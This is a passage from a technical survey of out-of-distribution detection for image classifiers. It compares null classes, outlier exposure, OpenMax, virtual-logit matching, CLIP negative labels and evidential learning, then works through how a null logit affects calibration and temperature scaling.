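| MNIST | Random direction | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| Clothing | Scaled noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 | 0.0 |
| Clothing | Random direction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| House numbers | Scaled noise | 99.4 | 99.4 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
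| House numbers | Random direction | 99.8 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random direction | 99.7 | 100.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random direction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

The linear null class gave erratic results. On CIFAR-100 it accepted 20.0% of distant inputs, with an error bar of 20.0. Assuming the bars are standard errors, these numbers would result if one of the five runs accepted every distant input and the other four accepted none. This fits the argument about slopes, since nothing in training determines which logit has the largest slope far from the data, and the outcome can therefore change between runs.

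These inputs lie far outside the valid range of pixel values, so a system that checks its inputs would reject them. The next table gives the FPR95 for more ordinary tests, averaged over six sets of unknown images, two of which are noise. DDU, a detector that fits a mixture of normal distributions to the features of a plain classifier, also had an FPR95 of 0% on all the distant inputs.

| Known classes | Plain | DDU | Outlier exposure | Linear null class | PreLoad |
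|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9 | 47.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Clothing | 70.6 | 35.1 | 31.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| House numbers | 23.7 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1 | 38.0 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

On these images, PreLoad did about as well as a linear null class. The squared features therefore seem to fix the problem with distant inputs while doing little or no harm elsewhere, but they don't help with realistic unknown images. DDU handled distant inputs equally well but was much worse on CIFAR images.

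PreLoad can also start from a trained classifier and fine-tune it with ten passes through the data instead of a hundred. This kept the FPR95 at 0% on distant inputs, but the results on the ordinary tests were clearly worse than with training from scratch, at 12.0% for CIFAR-10 and 39.5% for CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure with the same fine-tuning had higher rates of 20.0% and 70.6%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no difference between a null class and outlier exposure, which is hard to reconcile with the large advantage the other study found for a null class. The two studies used different networks, outliers, test images and training settings. Those differences probably explain more of the advantage than the null class itself does, because Bitterwolf and colleagues matched the training procedures closely and repeated the comparison in five settings.

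### Dependence on the chosen outliers

A null class trained on poorly chosen outliers can fail to detect other kinds. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the only outliers, its null probability detected new house numbers perfectly, but its FPR95 was 100% on uniform noise and averaged 54.3% over seven other sets of images. House numbers are so easy to tell from CIFAR-10 images that the network could separate them without learning anything more general.

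Li and colleagues show the same problem with a ResNet-18 trained on just two classes of CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. When they tested the null class on the other 96 classes, it worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Two outlier classes are a very narrow sample, so the test is little evidence of how well training on millions of varied images would work. They also argue that the designer must choose outliers representative of future unknown inputs, which is often impossible. A self-driving car, for example, may encounter different unknown objects every time.

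Selecting difficult outliers as training progresses can help in some cases. Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a null class this way. With Tiny Images as the source of outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with this method had an average FPR95 of 32.6%, compared with 34.8% for one with a null class trained on unselected outliers. On CIFAR-10 images, however, it did worse, at 90.6% compared with 81.6%. The two classifiers also had different architectures, so the selection may not fully explain these differences.

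Labels for the outliers can also help. Roy and colleagues (2021) built a classifier of skin diseases and used labelled examples of other diseases as outliers. They gave each of those other diseases its own output and added up the probabilities of these outputs to get the probability of "none". On their data, this worked much better than putting all the outliers into one class.

### Accuracy on shifted inputs

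Outlier training can also make a model worse at classifying familiar objects that look unusual. Li and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained by outlier exposure, testing both on corrupted CIFAR images and on photographs of the same classes from two other collections. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% on these shifted images, and also lowered it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It improved detection of unknown classes on most test sets, but not on MNIST, whose images look very different from the natural images used as outliers.

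Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain over a large, varied set of outlier images. An image with fog or heavy noise may share features with those outliers. They argue that for many applications, classifying such an image correctly matters more than flagging it as different.

The ideal output of outlier exposure, t_k, adds the same amount, (1 − p(in | x))/K, to every class, so it leaves the order of the classes unchanged. An ideal network would be less confident on a foggy photograph of a dog but would still predict "dog". The loss of accuracy must therefore come from what the real network learns, such as features that respond less to the details of unusual images, rather than from the objective.

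The size of the accuracy loss may also depend on the outliers and the training settings. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that outlier exposure barely changed accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, from 95.2% to 95.1%, and raised it from 96.3% to 97.1% on the ImageNet animals. They suggest that outliers can help a network learn better features, but they did not test accuracy on shifted images.

Li and colleagues measured this loss for outlier exposure, not for a null class, so it is unclear how much a null class would reduce accuracy. A network with a null class can also respond to a photograph of a dog in fog by raising p_0 without changing the ratios between the known classes' probabilities. If the system then rejects the photograph, the user gets no answer, but a system that must give an answer can ignore p_0 and choose the most likely known class.

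### A test on diseased leaves

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared several of these methods on the practical task of identifying diseases from photographs of apple leaves. The data had 15,675 images in five classes, one of them healthy leaves. The training outliers were 1,600 ImageNet-O images, which show objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies. The last three columns show FPR95 in percent.

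| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 93.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Separate sigmoids, no outliers | 94.2 | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6 | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 |
| Additional "none" output | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The additional output detected almost every unknown image and had the highest accuracy. It was a sixth sigmoid alongside five others, each with its own yes-or-no loss, so it did not share a softmax denominator with the known classes. The result is therefore not a direct test of the null class described in this section.

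Shah treats the additional output as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it requires labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 outliers. The difference in training matters more. The network with the additional output started again from ImageNet weights, while the other two methods fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier, outlier exposure with a much lower learning rate. Rashid and colleagues found that, on CIFAR images, fine-tuning gave worse detection than training from scratch, so the training procedure may explain part of the gap.

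The test images also favoured a detector that could recognise apple leaves in general, because cars, textures and even flowers look different from close-up photographs of leaves. A grower would more often need to detect an apple leaf with a disease outside the five classes, but none of the three test sets contained such leaves.

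## Building a null score without outlier examples

A null class trained on outliers works best on unknown inputs that resemble those outliers, and a designer may have no suitable examples. Other methods build the null logit without them, using sources such as the training data of the known classes, the features of a trained network or a dictionary. This null logit varies with the input, unlike the fixed constant C.

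### OpenMax: distance from the class means

A photograph of a hammerhead shark gives a high logit for "hammerhead", but usually also fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, use this pattern to recognise unknown inputs. If "hammerhead" has the highest logit but the other logits differ from their usual values for hammerheads, the image probably shows something else. Their method, OpenMax, needs no retraining:

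1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances (20 per class in the main experiments).
3. For a new image, take the m classes with the highest logits. For each one, compute F_k, the fitted probability of a distance smaller than the image's own. It is near 0 for a typical image and near 1 for a distant one.
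4. Multiply the logit of the class in rank r by w_k = 1 − F_k (m − r)/m.
5. Add up the amounts removed to get the null logit, z_0 = Σ_k z_k (1 − w_k), and apply a softmax to all K + 1 logits.

Step 4 uses F_k, as described in the text and in *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020), but the printed algorithm has 1 − F_k in its place.

The table shows these steps for the two photographs from earlier sections, with m = 3. The typical photograph has F = 0 for every class, and the distant one has F = 0.9 for cat and 0.5 for dog.

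| Logits | Distance | Cat | Dog | Horse | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | Typical | 0.920 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| (4, 1, 0) | Large | 0.233 | 0.108 | 0.047 | 0.612 |
| (−2, −5, −6) | Typical | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.874 |
| (−2, −5, −6) | Large | 0.751 | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.219 |

At typical distances the null logit is 0, so OpenMax gives the same result as the constant C = 1. A large distance raises the first photograph's null probability but lowers the second's, because removing part of a negative logit makes the null logit negative. OpenMax therefore relies on the leading logits being positive, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

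OpenMax also handles inputs far from the data when the m highest logits are positive. If these logits all grow as the input moves outward along a ray, every F_k tends to 1 and the null logit grows faster than the reduced class logits.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with m = 10 on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The test set had 50,000 ImageNet images, 15,000 images from about 360 other classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax confidence did at its best threshold. Part of this gain came from the fooling images, which raised one logit without reproducing the usual pattern in the others.

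OpenMax often accepts images of an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as another kind of shark, because they produce nearly the same pattern of logits. Bendale and Boult therefore also reject images whose highest probability is low. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more distances catches more unknown images but also rejects more known ones. They recommend choosing such settings with a search that includes a sample of unknown images, so OpenMax does not entirely avoid outlier examples.

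*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) adds that OpenMax does not improve the network's features for this task. Its null output is also hard to read as a probability, because the Weibull fit estimates how unusual a distance is for a known class, but no step estimates how common unknown inputs are or how far away they lie. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) calls the result a "pseudo-probability".

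### Placeholders: mixing the features of known classes

Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021) add a null output to a trained classifier in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*. They then fine-tune the whole network, including its features, using only known images and two kinds of substitute for outliers.

The first adds a second target for every known image. Besides the usual cross-entropy, the loss includes an extra term that removes the correct class and trains the network to choose "none" from what remains. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the class logits (4, 1, 0) and a null logit of 0. Without the cat logit, "none" has a probability of 0.21, so the extra loss is 1.55. Raising the null logit to 2 increases that probability to 0.67 and reduces the extra loss to 0.41. Training therefore pushes the null logit into second place, below the correct class but above the others. Zhou and colleagues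 expect it to come first on an unknown image, for which every known class is wrong.

The second substitute is an artificial outlier. The method takes two images of different classes, runs both through the first part of the network and mixes their features:

mixed features = λ × features of image 1 + (1 − λ) × features of image 2

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The rest of the network processes the mixture as usual and is trained to label it "none". Mixing pixels instead could produce something close to a third known class, and training would then push that class towards "none". Zhou and colleagues argue that mixing features is safer because the network can adjust them as it learns.

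Finally, the method adds a constant offset to the null logit, chosen so that the classifier accepts 95% of known validation images. The offset changes which inputs the classifier accepts but not their ranking by null probability. That probability is not calibrated, because the offset depends on the chosen acceptance rate and stays the same whether unknown inputs make up 1% of the data or half of it.

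The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over five random choices of classes.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | Softmax confidence | OpenMax | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of the house-number digits | The other 4 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 94.3 |
| 6 of CIFAR-10 | The other 4 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 89.1 |
| 4 of CIFAR-10 | 10 of CIFAR-100 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 96.0 |
| 4 of CIFAR-10 | 50 of CIFAR-100 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
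| 20 of Tiny ImageNet | The other 180 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 69.3 |

Placeholders improved considerably on softmax confidence here, while OpenMax barely did. Fine-tuning left accuracy on the known classes almost unchanged, at 92.6% compared with 92.8% on CIFAR-10. However, Zhou and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. In their own experiments on CIFAR-100, each substitute helped on its own, and using both worked best.

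Mixtures of known classes cover only the space between those classes. A car, for example, has features that no mixture of cats, dogs and horses contains. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) warns that known-class data may reveal too little about unknown classes when the training set is small or differs greatly from the test data.

### Virtual-logit matching: what the logits leave out

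A network's last layer turns a feature vector, often with hundreds or thousands of numbers, into K logits. Some changes to the features don't affect any logit, so two images can have the same logits but very different features. *ViM* (virtual-logit matching; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the feature information missing from the logits to compute a null logit for an already trained network.

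1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the output layer needs no constant terms.
2. Find the D directions that account for most of the variation in the training features. Together they span the principal space.
3. For a new image, compute the residual, the part of its feature vector outside the principal space.
4. Multiply the residual's length by a fixed scale to get the null logit, then apply a softmax to all K + 1 logits.

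The null logit is an image's residual length multiplied by a scale, which is the average highest logit on the training images divided by their average residual length. If these averages are 4 and 2, the scale is 2. For a photograph with the logits (4, 1, 0), a residual length of 2 gives a null logit of 4 and a null probability of 0.48. A residual length of 4 gives a null logit of 8 and a null probability of 0.98.

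The first of these photographs is a typical training image, but its null probability is close to one half. The scale makes the null logit as large as the highest class logit on average, so the output can be used to rank images but not as the probability that an image is an outlier. By the sigmoid identity from an earlier section, it ranks images by z_0 − L, the energy score plus the scaled residual.

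Wang and colleagues tested the method with ImageNet as the known classes. The table gives the AUROC in percent for BiT, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet.

| Unknown images | Energy | Residual alone | Virtual logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 84.8 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
| Textures | 81.1 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| iNaturalist | 84.5 | 76.8 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 63.6 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
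| Average | 78.5 | 84.1 | 90.9 |

The combination beat both of its parts on every set. Its advantage was much smaller on a vision transformer pretrained on a larger collection, where it averaged 96.2% and energy averaged 94.9%. The combination had the highest average AUROC on each of the six networks in the study, although some other methods had a lower FPR95 on one of them.

The method helps least when unknown images have small residuals. With BiT, the average residual was 8.16 for textures but 4.65 for iNaturalist, where another detector did better. The method needs enough training images to estimate the principal space (Wang and colleagues used 200,000), but it doesn't need their labels or any outlier examples.

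### Negative labels: a denominator full of words

Image-text models allow a more literal description of "none of these". CLIP, the best known, uses one network to turn images into vectors and another to turn text into vectors. Training brings the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's vector with those of the class names, so users can add a class by typing a word.

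In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) add thousands of words that name none of the known classes. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and measures each word's distance to every class name. It scores each word by the 5th percentile of these distances, rather than the minimum, to limit the effect of outlying class names. It then keeps the 10,000 words with the highest scores.

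The score for a familiar image is the known classes' share of an extended softmax:

score = Σ_k exp(s_k/τ) / (Σ_k exp(s_k/τ) + Σ_j exp(n_j/τ))

Here s_k is the image's similarity to class name k, n_j is its similarity to negative word j, and τ is a temperature of 0.01. The second sum replaces C and depends on the image.

The low temperature keeps the words from taking most of the probability just because there are so many of them. In CLIP, matching pairs typically have a similarity of about 0.3 and other pairs about 0.1. If one class name matches at 0.3 and all 10,000 words are at 0.1, the words together get a probability of about 0.00002. But if the best class reaches only 0.25 and a single word reaches 0.3, that word gets more than 99%.

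A known image may match an unrelated word by accident. To reduce the effect of such matches, Jiang and colleagues divide the words into 100 groups, compute a score for each group and average the results. In the last example, the matching word belongs to only one group, so the average null probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. Unknown images are still detectable because they tend to match words in many groups. The score depends heavily on the grouping, the number of words and the temperature, so it should be used to rank images and not be read as a probability.

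Jiang and colleagues also tested virtual-logit matching, which allows a direct comparison with ImageNet as the known classes. All the methods below use the same CLIP architecture, but the first three use a version fine-tuned on ImageNet, while the last two need only the class names. SUN is another collection of scene photographs. Every column except the last gives FPR95 in percent.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
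|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, fine-tuned | 58.4 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 81.6 |
| Energy, fine-tuned | 26.1 | 36.0 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 39.9 | 91.5 |
| Virtual logit, fine-tuned | 32.2 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 53.9 | 50.2 | 87.8 |
| Softmax over class names | 32.2 | 38.8 | 46.2 | 58.5 | 43.9 | 90.8 |
| Negative labels | 1.9 | 20.5 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 25.4 | 94.2 |

Negative labels did best on all four sets. The virtual logit did worse than plain energy on every set except textures, so its advantage in the earlier tests did not carry over to this network. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the SUN and Places images are indistinguishable from known ones, so no method can avoid some error on those sets.

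The average AUROC depends on which words are used and how many. The 100 words farthest from the known classes gave 53%, barely better than guessing, because they resemble almost no image, known or unknown. A random 100 words gave 90%. With 10,000 words, the farthest words did better than random ones, at 94.2% versus 92.0%. Using the 50,000 farthest words lowered the AUROC to 92.7%, since the later additions are closer to the known classes.

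The phrase around each word also affected the results. "The nice …" gave an average FPR95 of 25.4%, compared with 36.8% for "A photo of a …". Jiang and colleagues compared these options on the same four test sets that produced the headline figures, so those figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Adding the true names of the unknown classes lowered the FPR95 to 14.7%. This is an ideal case, but it suggests that better words could still help.

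The selection rule has a drawback when unknown classes resemble known ones. It removes words close to the class names, so a classifier with a "dog" class is unlikely to get "fox" as a negative word. When the known classes were 100 from ImageNet and the unknown ones were 10 others, the FPR95 was 40.2%, although softmax over the class names did worse, at 60.0%. The method is also outlier-free only in a limited sense, because CLIP's training data probably included captioned pictures of many "unknown" classes.

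*NegAS* (2026) extends the idea to object detection, which locates objects in an image as well as naming them. It takes candidate words from a large language model instead of a dictionary. It then scores each word by its lowest similarity to any class name and keeps the lowest-scoring words. As stated, this rule only requires a word to be unlike one class, while Jiang and colleagues require it to be unlike nearly all of them.

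### Evidential deep learning: the constant K

A classifier can also express doubt by reporting how much evidence supports its probabilities. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, train a network to output an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class. From these amounts they compute a belief b_k in each class and an uncertainty u:

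S = K + e_1 + … + e_K

b_k = e_k / S and u = K / S

The beliefs and u add up to 1. If there are ten classes, and one has 40 units of evidence while the others have none, then S is 50, the belief in that class is 0.8, and u is 0.2. With no evidence for any class, u is 1.

If the evidence is the exponential of the logit, e_k = exp(z_k), the uncertainty becomes

u = K / (K + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

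This is the null probability with C = K, and the beliefs are the known-class probabilities from the same formula. Ranking inputs by u is then identical to ranking them by the energy score. Sensoy and colleagues instead used ReLU. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses softplus, ln(1 + exp(z_k)), a smooth version of ReLU. The choice has a large effect on u, as the two photographs from earlier sections show:

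| Logits | Exponential | Softplus | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.049 | 0.332 | 0.375 |
| (−2, −5, −6) | 0.954 | 0.957 | 1.000 |

The formula matches that of a null class, but u has a different meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) describes it as belief assigned to the whole set of known classes, so u = 1 means that the input could belong to any of them. A null probability of 1 means that it belongs to none. To obtain class probabilities, the underlying theory shares u among the known classes according to their base rates, as *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) explains. With equal base rates, the result is

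p̂_k = b_k + u/K = (e_k + 1) / S

These probabilities again add up to 1 over the known classes. If a photograph of a car provides no evidence for any of the three animals, each animal gets a probability of 1/3.

The evidence also defines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its average is p̂, and it becomes narrower as S grows. Sensoy and colleagues train the network with the following loss, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

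loss = Σ_k [(y_k − p̂_k)² + p̂_k (1 − p̂_k)/(S + 1)] + λ × penalty

The first term of the squared-error loss rewards accurate probabilities, and the second rewards a narrow distribution. A penalty discourages evidence for wrong classes, and its weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. Squared error was preferred because two losses based on cross-entropy produced excessively high beliefs.

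Sensoy and colleagues showed pictures of letters to a small network trained on MNIST digits, and images from the other five CIFAR-10 classes to a network trained on five of them. On these unknown inputs, the evidential networks' predictions were much closer to an even split than those of ordinary softmax networks, ensembles and several Bayesian methods. On the known classes, the evidential networks' accuracy was 99.3% for MNIST, compared with 99.4% for softmax, and 83% for CIFAR-10, compared with 76%. To compare the methods fairly, Sensoy and colleagues measured the entropy of p̂ on unknown inputs, so these tests do not directly show how well u detects such inputs.

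Bengs and colleagues (2022), Shen and colleagues (2024) and Juergens and colleagues (2024) object that u reflects the training loss more than a lack of knowledge. For example, suppose a network trained with the loss above has two classes, and photographs of a certain kind show a cat 80% of the time and a dog otherwise. If the network can output any evidence for these photographs, the average loss at λ = 1 is lowest with about 1.9 units for cat and none for dog, which makes u about 0.52. At λ = 0.1, the average loss is lowest when u is about 0.26. Neither value depends on how many such photographs are in the training set, although a million should leave much less doubt about the proportions than a hundred.

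If every photograph of that kind shows a cat, the penalty is zero when there is no evidence for dog. The loss then keeps falling as the evidence for cat grows, so the ideal u is zero even if the training set has only one such photograph. The evidence is therefore not a count of observations. For inputs unlike any in the training set, the loss does not specify u.

One reply is that u can be useful without measuring knowledge, as long as it is higher for predictions that are likely to be wrong. Sensoy and colleagues found that accuracy rose towards 100% as they discarded more of the predictions with high u. This supports using u to decide which predictions to reject, but it does not answer the objection, because u can rank predictions well even if its values depend on λ. The class probabilities p̂_k are easier to justify as probabilities, since squared error is a proper scoring rule, but the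 other two terms of the loss pull them away from the true frequencies. In the example with λ = 1, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.80.

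## What a null class does to calibration

Without a null class, a classifier's softmax output for "cat" estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat, given that it shows one of the known classes. Adding a null class removes that condition, so the correct probability depends on what fraction of the incoming photographs are outliers. The same network can therefore be well calibrated on one stream of photographs and badly calibrated on another with a different fraction of outliers.

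### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 photographs a plain softmax confidence of 0.90 and a null probability of 0.10. The probability of the top class is 0.90 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81. The table shows the accuracy if 90% of predictions on familiar photographs are right and every prediction on an outlier is wrong.

| Outliers | Familiar photographs | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
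|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 100 | 900 | 810 | 81% |
| 500 | 500 | 450 | 45% |

The stated confidence of 0.81 is correct only if a tenth of the inputs with these outputs are outliers. On data with no outliers, it is 0.09 too low, whereas the plain softmax was perfectly calibrated.

"Is this classifier calibrated?" can therefore mean three things:

- **Calibration on mixed traffic.** Do all K + 1 probabilities match the frequencies over everything the system receives, including outliers?
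- **Calibration among accepted inputs.** Once the system has rejected the inputs with a high null probability, do the class probabilities match the frequencies among the rest?
- **Calibration of p_0.** Of the inputs with a null probability of 0.10, are 10% outliers?

If the frequencies match for every combination of the K + 1 outputs, the answer to all three questions is yes, because both p_0 and the decision to reject depend only on those outputs. But the usual ECE checks only the top class, which is not enough. Suppose 200 photographs have a top-class probability of 0.60. Half have a p_0 of 0.05 and an accuracy of 70%, and the other half have a p_0 of 0.35 and an accuracy of 50%. The overall accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is zero. If the system rejects every photograph with p_0 above 0.2, the remaining predictions are 70% accurate, but their stated probability is still 0.60.

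The class probabilities can also be poor even when p_0 is calibrated. The network may estimate the chance of an outlier correctly and still be overconfident about cats versus dogs. A p_0 that is the same for every input can be calibrated but useless, like the constant predictor in the first section.

### Correcting for the share of outliers

The null probability of a trained null class reflects the share of outliers in the training data. By Bayes' theorem, an ideal network satisfies

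p_0 / (1 − p_0) = (p(x | out) / p(x | in)) × (share of outliers / share of known examples)

The first ratio compares how common the input x is among outliers with how common it is among known examples, and it does not depend on how many outliers there are. The second ratio is the odds that a training example is an outlier. If these odds change but the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same, the left side changes by the same factor.

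The sigmoid identity from an earlier section gives p_0 / (1 − p_0) = exp(b − L). Multiplying these odds by a factor is therefore the same as adding its logarithm to the null logit:

new b = b + ln(new odds / training odds)

Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of outliers and known examples gives a photograph a null probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one input in 100 is an outlier after deployment, the prior odds of an outlier are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The photograph's odds become 9 × 1/99, or 0.091, and its null probability falls to 0.083. The last column of the table assumes that the plain softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.80.

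| Outliers to known inputs in use | Change in b | p_0 | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.080 |
| 1:9 | −2.20 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1:99 | −4.60 | 0.083 | 0.733 |
| 1:999 | −6.91 | 0.009 | 0.793 |

If the null logit varies with the input, the correction still adds the same number to it for every input. It never changes the ratios between the known classes, but it can change which option is most likely. In the example, that option is "none" at 1:1 and "cat" at 1:99.

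Detection tests cannot show whether the correction is needed. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that an ideal detector ranks inputs in the same order for any share of outliers, so its AUROC and FPR95 do not change.

Training often weights the loss on outliers by a factor λ. This has the same effect as multiplying the number of outliers by λ, so the training odds in the formula should be multiplied by λ too. With equal numbers of outliers and known examples and λ = 0.5, the odds of outlier to known are 1:2.

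The correction requires an estimate of how common outliers are in deployment, which usually means labelling a sample of real inputs. If 1% of inputs are outliers, a sample of 1,000 contains about 10, give or take 3. For the photograph above, that uncertainty alone gives a corrected null probability from about 0.06 to 0.11.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the outliers are of the same kind as in training. If the training outliers were random internet photographs and the outliers in use are animals outside the known classes, p(x | out) is different, and adding a constant to b can't correct for that. The share of each known class must also stay the same.

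### Temperature with a null logit

Dividing the logits by a temperature never changes the prediction of a plain softmax, but it can change the prediction of a softmax with a null logit b, unless b is divided too. The table uses the logits (4, 1, 0) for cat, dog and horse, and b = 2.

| Scaling | Cat | Dog | Horse | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.831 | 0.041 | 0.015 | 0.112 |
| T = 3, class logits only | 0.279 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.544 |
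| T = 3, all logits | 0.466 | 0.172 | 0.123 | 0.239 |

Dividing only the class logits reduces the cat logit from 4 to 1.33, which is below the null logit of 2, so the answer changes to "none". Dividing b as well keeps the K + 1 logits in the same order, so the answer cannot change. The two methods are identical when C = 1, because b is then 0 and dividing it has no effect.

A temperature fitted to improve the class probabilities also changes the null probability, even when the prediction stays the same. With C = 1, the null probability for the familiar photograph, with logits (4, 1, 0), rises from 0.017 at T = 1 to 0.139 at T = 3. For the unfamiliar photograph, with logits (−2, −5, −6), it falls from 0.874 to 0.544. As T grows, both approach C / (C + K), which is 0.25 here. A value of b chosen before temperature scaling therefore needs to be refitted.

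A high temperature can also change how p_0 ranks inputs. When T is large, exp(z_k / T) is close to 1 + z_k / T, so the log-sum-exp of the scaled logits is approximately

ln K + z̄ / T

where z̄ is the average class logit. The null probability then ranks inputs by their average logit instead of mainly by their largest ones. If ordinary training has left the average close to zero for every input, this ranking is nearly useless.

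### Fitting the temperature and the null logit together

Both numbers can be fitted at once on a calibration set that contains known examples and outliers. With β = 1/T and b left undivided, the loss on a known example of class y is

−β z_y + ln(exp(b) + exp(β z_1) + … + exp(β z_K))

and the loss on an outlier is

−b + ln(exp(b) + exp(β z_1) + … + exp(β z_K))

Every exponent is linear in β and b. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, and adding a linear term keeps it convex. The average loss is therefore convex in β and b together, so any local minimum is global.

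Dividing b by T as well would put the product βb in the exponent. But fitting that product as a single number gives exactly the same set of models, so the choice matters only when someone later changes T without changing b.

When the calibration loss is at its minimum, the average null probability equals the share of outliers in the calibration set. An earlier example had 100 photographs with the logits 4, 1 and 0 in some order, and the class with logit 4 was correct for 74 of them. Adding 25 outliers with the same logits leaves the best temperature at 1.98, and the best b is about 0.94, which gives a null probability of 0.20. The top class then has a probability of 0.739 × 0.80 = 0.59, which matches its accuracy of 74 out of 125.

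If the calibration set has no outliers, the loss has no minimum in b, because lowering b always reduces the loss on known examples. If the set has outliers, but in a different proportion than the system's inputs will in use, the correction above applies to the fitted b.

A single temperature may not suit both jobs, since β controls the confidence between known classes as well as how strongly p_0 responds to the logits. The product form allows separate fits:

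p_0 = sigmoid(b − a L)

p_k = (1 − p_0) × softmax_k(z / T)

Here L is computed from the unscaled logits. The loss on a known example is the sum of a term that contains only T and a term that contains only a and b. We can therefore fit T on known examples in the usual way, and fit a and b by logistic regression on known examples and outliers. The model is still a softmax over K + 1 logits, but the null logit now varies with the input.

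### Unified uncertainty calibration

In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) propose a way to fit a null logit without using outliers. They start from any score u that measures how unfamiliar an input is, such as minus its largest logit or its distance from the nearest validation images in feature space.

The usual way to use such a score is to reject an input if u exceeds a threshold and otherwise classify it with the plain softmax. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call this reject-or-classify, and it amounts to a null probability of either 0 or 1. If the threshold rejects 5% of familiar images, each of those images gets a probability of zero for its correct class, so the cross-entropy is infinite.

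Their method replaces the hard threshold with a fitted logit:

1. Fit a temperature T on familiar validation images.
2. Find the value of u that 5% of these images exceed.
3. Relabel those 5% as "none".
4. Fit a function τ that turns u into a null logit, by minimising cross-entropy on the relabelled images.

The output is a softmax over z_1/T, …, z_K/T and τ(u). "None" is the most likely option when τ(u) exceeds the largest scaled class logit. An unusual image can still get a class label if one of its class logits is high enough, and an image with an ordinary u can get "none" if all its class logits are low.

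All the images labelled "none" belong to known classes, so the resulting p_0 does not estimate how often inputs are outliers. If τ has an adjustable offset, the fit makes the average null probability 5% on images from known classes, whether outliers will later make up 1% of inputs or half of them. The frequency correction does not apply either, because the calibration set contains no real outliers, so there are no odds to correct.

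Another problem with the loss is that minimising it completely would reproduce reject-or-classify. Whether an image counts as "none" depends only on u, so a function τ that jumps from a very low to a very high value at the threshold fits the labels perfectly. Even a straight line can approach this jump if its slope grows without limit. The intermediate probabilities must therefore come from something that keeps the fit from reaching that limit, such as early stopping.

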